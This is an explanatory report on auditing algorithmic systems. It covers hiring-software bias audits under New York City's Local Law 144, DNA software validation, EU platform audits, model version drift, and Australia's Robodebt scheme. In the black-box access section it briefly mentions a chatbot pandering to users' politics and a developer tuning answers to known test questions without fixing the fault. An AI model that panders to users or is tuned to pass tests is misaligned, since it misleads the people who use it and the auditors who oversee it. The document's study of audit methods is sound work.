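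A large employer has the same difficulty with a small group. Adding more men hardly helps, because the auditor would need about 190 women even with an unlimited number of men. Groups defined by both sex and ethnicity are smaller still. If she compares many groups, she also risks false alarms. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap in perfectly fair software, so she should name the main comparison beforehand or use a stricter threshold for each.

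The vendor could pool applicants from all its customers, but the average may not show the effect of one employer's cut-off. The auditor could instead send the software pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or in a two-year gap like Leila's. She can test as many pairs as her budget allows, but the results apply to real applicants only if the invented CVs resemble theirs. A good report gives the size of each group and the margin of error, and explains where the data came from.

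### A standard that is too easy to meet

American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA that may be a mixture from several people. It calculates how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the mixture than if he didn't. One program, STRmix, has contributed to more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide, according to its developers. Each laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests. One purpose of testing is to find out which kinds of sample the software can't handle, so that the laboratory won't use it on them.

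In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) checked the standard against five reports on STRmix from four laboratories, totalling more than 280 pages. All five complied on a generous reading, but none used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample.

The tests also left out much of what can go wrong in practice. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample. New York City's analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software failed to link some real contributors to the DNA as a result. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number, which an analyst would not know in a real case. In all five reports, the laboratories measured accuracy only on DNA from a single person, which is among the easiest to analyse. Maryland's laboratory reported that the software missed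 up to 16% of true contributors and called this performance "as expected", but it had not said what error rate it would accept.

Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. Laboratories can "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, as the standard directs, without measuring how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong result. The standard is also unclear about who must do the work, and the developer's copyright notice on two reports suggests that it carried out some of the testing. This can affect trials. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

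The five reports may not be typical, since most laboratories don't publish theirs. Three of them predate the standard and only one claims to comply with it, so the study shows what the standard permits but not how it changed anyone's behaviour. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, but anyone can check the published reports to confirm that the limits are missing.

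The garden-centre chain can avoid the worst of this by writing down the largest acceptable gap, the smallest acceptable sample and the consequence of failure before the auditor starts. For example, if the software fails for applicants with career gaps, a person must read those applications until the vendor fixes it.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor's access depends partly on their relationship to the organisation being audited. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third parties, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. The internal auditors that Raji and colleagues describe could ask for any document, but a journalist may only be able to use the product and record what happens.

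| Access | What the auditor can establish | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs ("black-box") | Error rates, gaps between groups, behaviour on invented cases | Why the system behaves this way; that it has no rare failures |
| Model internals ("white-box") | Which inputs are most likely to make it fail; which traits it represents; hidden abilities | Why the developer made its choices |
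| Training data and company documents ("outside-the-box") | Where a fault came from; what the company knew and did about it | How the finished model behaves |

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Developers can build many different models from the same data, so an auditor who sees only the data can't tell how the final model treats anyone. Testing the model itself avoids this problem, and the same test works on a competitor's product or next year's version. Black-box testing also reveals fewer trade secrets.

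In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) stress how much an audit can miss when it relies on black-box access. Nobody can try every possible input, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access she can only collect examples, but with access to the internals she can check whether the model distinguishes conservative from liberal users. If it doesn't, she has stronger evidence that it won't pander to either. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

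An auditor can find the source of a problem in documents before anybody measures the harm. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook's news feed, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Only in 2019 did the company's data scientists find that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked about that weight much earlier.

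The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than the minimum. How much more depends on the claim. The chain's auditor can measure a gap between men and women using only the scores and each applicant's sex. She would probably need the model or its training data to say why career gaps lower the score, and she would need the chain's own files to find out who chose the cut-off of 60.

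Companies often refuse deeper access for fear of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or work in a secure room on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. They argue that auditors could be no riskier than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. If the company still refuses, the auditor should list in her report what she asked for and didn't get.

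### When the model changes

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. If a vendor builds its product on another company's language model, that company can change the model without asking the vendor or the auditor.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly an audit can go out of date. Language models from five companies decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, based on a pitch that stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that, collecting 248,400 decisions in total.

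Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired and one was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name but showed a different pattern of bias. It had offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders in the first round, and about €13,000 more a year later. An advantage for French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest test.

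The replacements for the retired models differed too. DeepSeek's older model gave elite founders about €30,000 more than other founders when it funded both. Its successor cut this gap to about €9,000 but widened the gap in the chance of getting any money from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

The companies' stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice when their own policies required six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one. It announced this in a changelog but not in the model's answers. None of the contracts that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model.

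Facchini can't say why GPT-4.1 changed, and there is no record of which model produced the 2025 answers. For six of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least twice the change over the following five weeks, which suggests more than ordinary variation. But one of Anthropic's models shifted noticeably within those five weeks, and a single repeat isn't enough to tell whether that was normal. Every model favoured elite founders in every round on the original pitch, so the direction of the main bias was stable. An audit covering several of a company's models may therefore stay useful longer than an audit of one.

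An annual audit doesn't suit a product like this. The chain's contract should require the version records and notice of updates that Tomas's bank needed from its scorer, and should also require the vendor to use a fixed model version where it can. The auditor can keep her invented CVs and resend them whenever the version changes, which would cost far less than a new audit.

### Audits of the largest platforms

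The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company publishes the report and sends it to the European Commission, which enforces these rules.

The first reports, on 19 services, appeared in late 2024. Holznagel (2025) read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found them unambitious. When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the law as its criteria and let Facebook's owner, Meta, define vague words such as "promptly". Under their contract, EY would not interpret the law. EY also skipped 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was already investigating them. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no opinion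 on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms.

Auditors had some reason to be careful, since the law was new and had few benchmarks. Their industry group advised against giving opinions on matters under investigation because the Commission might hold evidence that auditors hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this advice in the Act. Following it also removes a second opinion on the obligations that the regulator suspects a platform of breaching.

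Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace part of the problem to methods borrowed from financial auditing. The auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok followed a general assurance standard under which they inspect documents, interview managers and repeat procedures. These methods are better suited to an approval process that works the same way every day than to a recommender system that responds differently to every user. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read the explanations without testing them would have missed this. Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users, for example to see whether accounts that appear to belong to teenagers receive advertising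 based on profiling.

X, formerly Twitter, had a more critical auditor. FTI Consulting gave it negative opinions on how it assessed and reduced risks to society, even though the Commission was investigating the same obligations. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation.

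Reported results improved in the second round of audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services, found that 79% of opinions on individual obligations were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, and its figures don't show whether the improvement came from better conduct or more lenient auditing. X, for example, had no negative opinion on any obligation in the second round.

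The overall verdicts are even harder to compare. They were negative for 19 of the 23 services. X's auditor gave a negative verdict because of the number of open investigations, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall verdict for the same reason. Readers should therefore skip the overall verdict and look up the obligation they care about, the test the auditor performed and the list of omissions.

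The reports do contain some useful facts. The public learned from one of them that Facebook waits for seven infringements in a year before blocking a user who keeps posting illegal content, at first for 24 hours, and critics can now dispute that threshold.

By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations, of which it had concluded three. Two ended in binding commitments. In the third, the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The audits can't have prompted the X case, because the Commission opened it in 2023, before the first reports existed. According to Albert, the Commission relies on its own legal findings when it imposes a fine. The audits may have helped its staff in the background, but neither Albert nor KPMG identifies a penalty that resulted from an audit.

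### Who pays the auditor

Platforms choose their auditors and pay for the audits, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes. Companies also pay for their financial audits, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if she has no contract with the organisation she audits, or if it pays her but strict safeguards protect her from conflicts of interest. Several of the safeguards they and others propose already exist in finance.

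| Safeguard | In financial auditing | Difficulty with algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| No other services for the same client | US law bans many of them | The client can still threaten to change auditor |
| Liability for false assurance | Investors can sometimes sue | Auditors may avoid giving opinions |
| Accreditation and inspection | Public bodies oversee audit firms | Inspectors have few agreed standards to apply |
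| Regular change of auditor | EU rules require it for listed companies | A company can use the change to remove a critic |
| Selection by a public body | Unusual | The body needs money and technical staff |

Safeguards in financial auditing don't prevent every failure. In 2025 a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a matter unrelated to X. The regulator could do this because it had the power to inspect the firm's work. Auditors of algorithms seldom face a comparable inspector, and they lack rules as detailed as those a financial auditor uses to check a balance sheet.

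Albert thinks that the platforms' auditors withhold opinions partly because the Commission might later contradict them and expose them to legal claims. Making auditors liable for their mistakes could add to this problem, so regulators should publish clearer criteria first. The Digital Services Act limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform, but this didn't stop X from replacing FTI after one round. X couldn't have done so if the Commission selected the auditors, and the platforms could still cover the cost through a levy. A cheaper alternative is a fixed term of several years that the platform can't end without the Commission's consent.

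Many clients' contracts keep audit results secret. Lam and colleagues, whose own firm sells audits, propose requiring auditors to publish their criteria and at least a limited version of the results. They would also let companies run the tests and have auditors check the evidence, so that auditors don't judge their own work. They accept that this increases the risk of rubber-stamping. Auditors could reduce that risk by choosing some of the test cases and repeating a few of the company's tests without notice.

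The garden-centre chain can adopt some of these safeguards without a new law. It can appoint an auditor for three years, agree a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and refuse any firm that also advises the vendor. The contract should let the auditor publish the criteria, the group sizes, the access she received and any failures, without the vendor's approval. If the vendor's trade secrets must be left out of the public version, she can send the full report to the employment regulator.

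## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers that use commercial hiring software to have it audited for bias every year. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Enforcement began in July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since examined how it is going.

### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. The software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

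The law would cover the chain's software, because nobody opens a file that scores below 60. If the score instead made up 30% of a candidate's total and a manager's reading of the CV made up the other 70%, the same software would fall outside the law, even with the same faults. The law also doesn't cover software that searches for people to invite to apply, because they haven't yet applied.

An employer that uses covered software has three duties:

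- It must make sure that an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop it or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors.
- It must publish a summary on its website. This gives the source of the data, the size of each group, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.
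- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the software and which characteristics the software assesses. A general notice on its careers page is enough. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost about $547,000. Each missing notice is also a separate violation. The vendor has no duties under this law, even if it sells the same software to hundreds of employers.

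Local Law 144 doesn't require software to meet any standard in its audit. If an audit showed that the software selects Black women at a third of the rate of white men, that law would let the employer publish the figure and keep using the software. Discrimination law still applies, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not show how the software treats career gaps like Leila's, or reveal the age and disability discrimination that Mobley alleges against Workday.

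### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

> impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and the software selects 50 from the first and 45 from the second. The second group's ratio is 45% ÷ 50%, or 0.9.

American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. The rule isn't in Local Law 144, but lawyers and researchers use it to interpret the audit results.

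Now suppose that another 20 people applied without stating their group. The auditor must report how many there were and leave them out of the calculation. She isn't allowed to infer their group, for example from their names. If they all belonged to the second group, its ratio could lie anywhere in a wide range:

| The 20 unknown applicants | Second group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
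| Left out | 45 of 100, or 45% | 0.90 |
| All in the second group, all rejected | 45 of 120, or 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All in the second group, all selected | 65 of 120, or 54.2% | 1.08 |

In the last row, the second group now has the highest selection rate, so under the law's formula its ratio would be 1 and the first group's would be 0.92. If the first group's rate stays at 50%, the second group's ratio falls below 0.8 only if at least 13 of the 20 are rejected members of that group.

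A different problem is that selecting one more person from a small group can move its impact ratio from below 0.8 to well above it. The city's own worked example has 2,571 invented applicants and 23 impact ratios, only one of which is below 0.8. That ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the software selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor could omit their ratio, but the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate.

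If the software only gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for the whole sample, but employers may set their cut-offs elsewhere. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply to the garden-centre chain and 50 of each score above the median of 45, the published ratio is 1. But if the chain only opens the files of applicants who score at least 60, and 30 men and 15 women do, the ratio for opened files is 0.5.

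### Missing audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Wright and colleagues checked what the students found and wrote to employers to ask what the search had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for shops and warehouses.

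Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may also have put the audit where applicants won't find it, be waiting for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, but an outsider can't tell which one applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, which they didn't have to prove.

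In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

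Employers have a good reason to hide bad results. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's penalties. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, because the employer that removed its report may have stopped using the software. But their evidence is consistent with hiding, and the published ratios may well make hiring software look fairer than it is.

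### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for about 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applications, but the law may not cover much of it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because one low ratio among 20 or more is enough for an audit to be counted. The city's own worked example would be counted too. Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each breakdown by sex, by race, or by both. Of these breakdowns, 23% included a low ratio, and none of those was by sex alone.

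Missing data makes even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range of each ratio, using the same method as in the table above. For 70% of the ratios, the lower end of the range was below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumes every unknown applicant belongs to the same group, which is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and ethnicity, the share fell to 28%.

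About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of data from real hiring. Employers can do this when they have too little data of their own, and the city has set no standards for test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the software. In other test data, every group had the same selection rate.

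The rules also let employers pool their data, as long as each one contributes some. Reports on software from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Applicants often can't tell how much of the data came from the company they are applying to.

Employers are equally hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the software, which the law requires employers to publish.

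Readers who skip the numbers may be misled. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### One problem in 32 companies

The State Comptroller, who also criticised the city's list of its own algorithms, examined how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In his audit, published in December 2025, he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

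The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain.

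The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some of which involved the auditors' independence or the data they used. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies the department reviewed came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The department therefore couldn't have found an employer that had unlawfully failed to publish an audit, and neither could the Comptroller, who later reviewed the same companies.

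The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and check audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It cited a lack of resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because the department had barely looked for such evidence. Timko and Schmidt, who summarise the reply, work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

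It is less clear how far the department can go without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The text lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without a prior complaint, but it contains no specific power to demand an employer's records. The department can therefore check websites at any time, but it may struggle to find out how much weight an employer gives to a score.

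### What changed in 2026

The department has become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, though mostly on subjects other than hiring software. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists hidden fees and subscription traps among the department's first priorities. In November, WilmerHale told companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher enforcement from a department with more money and staff.

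The department can win large penalties when it pursues a case. DCWP reports that one employment agency it sued must pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution, though that case was not about Local Law 144. The department's proposed rule on AI is not about Local Law 144 either. It would make companies tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and let them speak to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

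No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, although the department may have settled cases without announcing them. It is also unclear how many of its promises to the Comptroller it has kept. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

### The case for the law

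The department can fairly say that it was given a difficult job and no money to do it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its previous head told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination. When the law passed, nobody had defined a bias audit. The department held hearings, consulted auditors, employers and civil rights groups, and took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach". Starting with heavy fines might have punished employers for misunderstanding rules that were new to everyone.

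Defenders can also argue that the law didn't need a pass mark. The four-fifths rule is crude, and in a small group one person's result can move a ratio across the line. Discrimination law already provides a standard, so the audits only have to supply the evidence. This is reasonable, but it depends on employers publishing results that could be used against them, and the law makes that easy to avoid.

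The best argument for the law is that it changes what employers do before anyone complains. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers stop, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them that it uses such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers giving up on the tools. It is unknown whether applicants benefit from this. Human recruiters discriminate too, and the law doesn't require audits of them.

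The law has also made 116 audits public for researchers to analyse, which is more than most places have. Without the audits, nobody outside these companies would know how much demographic data is missing.

### Repairs and their costs

The law fails for several separate reasons, and a repair for one may do nothing about the others.

| Cause of failure | Proposed repair | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
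| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result (Wright and colleagues) | More employers pay for audits, including some that barely look at the score |
| Auditors don't know some applicants' sex or ethnicity | Publish the selection rate for unknown applicants and the possible range of each ratio (Gerchick and colleagues) | Little extra work, but some ranges will be too wide to be useful |
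| Test data and pooled data hide what an employer does | Explain where the data came from and report results across the whole range of scores (Gerchick and colleagues) | Longer reports, and small samples for individual employers |
| Audits are scattered and disappear | Make employers file audits with the city, which keeps every version online in a standard format (Gerchick and colleagues) | The city has to run the site, and bad results become easier to find |
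| The department waits for complaints | Look for violations using other leads, such as federal discrimination cases (the Comptroller) | Investigators and technical staff |
| Bad results have no consequences | Set a minimum impact ratio (Wright and colleagues) | An arbitrary line that small groups may cross by chance |

The city should first extend the law to every tool that scores applicants. Otherwise, a public collection would contain audits only from employers that admit the law applies to them, and it would give other employers another reason not to admit it. An investigator who found no audit would still have to establish how much weight the employer gave to the score. Under the broader law, she would only need to show that the employer used a scoring tool. An employer that treats the score as a minor factor would then pay for an audit it may not need, so the city could exempt very small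 employers.

The easiest fix is to report the unknown applicants' results. In the earlier example, suppose the employer's records show that the software selected 10 of the 20 unknown applicants. At worst, the second group includes all 10 who were rejected and none who were selected. Its ratio then falls to 0.82 instead of 0.75, if the first group's rate stays the same. The auditor can calculate this without asking applicants for more information.

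A minimum ratio is riskier. If the city set one before fixing the data rules, an employer could meet it with test data that gives every group the same selection rate. The city would also have to decide how to treat groups as small as the 17 women in its own example, perhaps by combining several years of data.

Wright and colleagues also discuss a "safe harbour", which would protect employers from liability for publishing an audit. This would remove a reason to hide low ratios, but it could also take away evidence that rejected applicants need in court. The city also couldn't protect employers from federal law. A narrower version might protect an employer only while it fixes a problem its audit revealed, and leave past applicants free to sue.

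Gerchick and colleagues would extend the audits to other characteristics, including age, disability and pregnancy. This would cover more of the discrimination that applicants allege. But employers would have to ask applicants for more sensitive information, and many already decline to give their sex or ethnicity. Auditors could instead use pairs of invented CVs to test for discrimination based on some of these characteristics.

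## When a welfare agency's system is wrong

A job applicant rejected by hiring software in New York can try another employer, but someone on benefits has to deal with the one agency that pays them, which may also be able to take money from their next payment or tax refund. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, welfare agencies wrongly pursued people for years. Amsterdam tested a third system, Smart Check, and abandoned it. In all three cases, some people had the power to stop the system, and the outcome depended on what they knew and when they acted.

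### The arithmetic of a false debt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The department's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

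Kyrou (2024) writes in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that before Robodebt, an officer reviewed the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the software's figure. If she didn't reply, or the department rejected her explanation, it recorded a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee", usually without anyone looking at the case.

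Suppose Jodie earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
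|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due if the average were right | None claimed | A$125 |
| False overpayment | None | A$425 |

The software would bill Jodie A$5,525 for her 13 fortnights on benefits, and the fee would raise this to about A$6,078, although she owes nothing. Averaging tends to hurt people like her because it shifts income from their better-paid months into the months when they earn least, which is when they claim benefits.

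Anyone with a calculator and a set of payslips could find this mistake, so the obstacle was not an opaque model. But Jodie might no longer have the payslips, because the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

The department knew that averaging was unreliable. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts it calculated by hand. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released this figure in an official summary of the later Royal Commission's report. The figure includes small differences, but it was reason enough to check each debt before demanding payment.

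According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people through the scheme. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

### Who knew about Robodebt

Government lawyers were the first people who could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with that law. In February 2015 their minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing which said that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials at Human Services had written a Cabinet paper that didn't mention averaging and said that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved a package that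 it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the commission's findings against him.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel a debt, but only for the person who appealed. Its first-level hearings were private and it didn't publish the decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, its members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114. In a March 2017 case, the law professor Terry Carney held that averaging was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing and put questions of law to it. The department didn't attend, and its written reply didn't answer two of the questions.

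The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging such rulings, but the department kept using averaging because some tribunal members still accepted it. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions. Kyrou recounts that an official advised against one appeal in May 2018 because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By accepting each defeat, the department could lose hundreds of times without having to change its method. In an article for the University of Sydney (2023), Carney accuses the government of having "gamed" the tribunal.

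The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the system in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation.

Journalists had been reporting on the scheme since late 2016, when the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. The Royal Commission found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, responded by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of his power. It concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then.

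The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. That month a class action began, and in a separate Federal Court case the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. Unlike the tribunal's private rulings, this result was public, and officials couldn't easily treat it as one member's opinion.

### Compensation and sanctions in Australia

The class action first settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These suggested that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claimants could then allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires knowledge of, or recklessness about, both the unlawfulness and the harm. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement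 of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation.

The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a payment. If the government collected a false debt from them, they can take A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand for repayment harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The administrators expect to pay the last individual claims by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

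After several class actions, the scheme has cost taxpayers more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the government had hoped to save.

Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison.

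The commission referred neither Wilson nor Withnell for prosecution, because it didn't have enough evidence that a criminal court could use. Key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. An inquiry that can force people to answer may therefore establish what happened without making it possible to punish them. The Greens said the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point (2026).

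### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, politicians pressed the authority to crack down after fraudsters took about €4 million in a benefits scam in 2013. To select applications for checks, the authority used a risk-scoring model that estimated how likely an application was to contain a mistake.

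A check could ruin a family because the authority treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a mother received €12,000 in a year but couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials and judges were responsible for the size of the debts, although the model affected who was checked.

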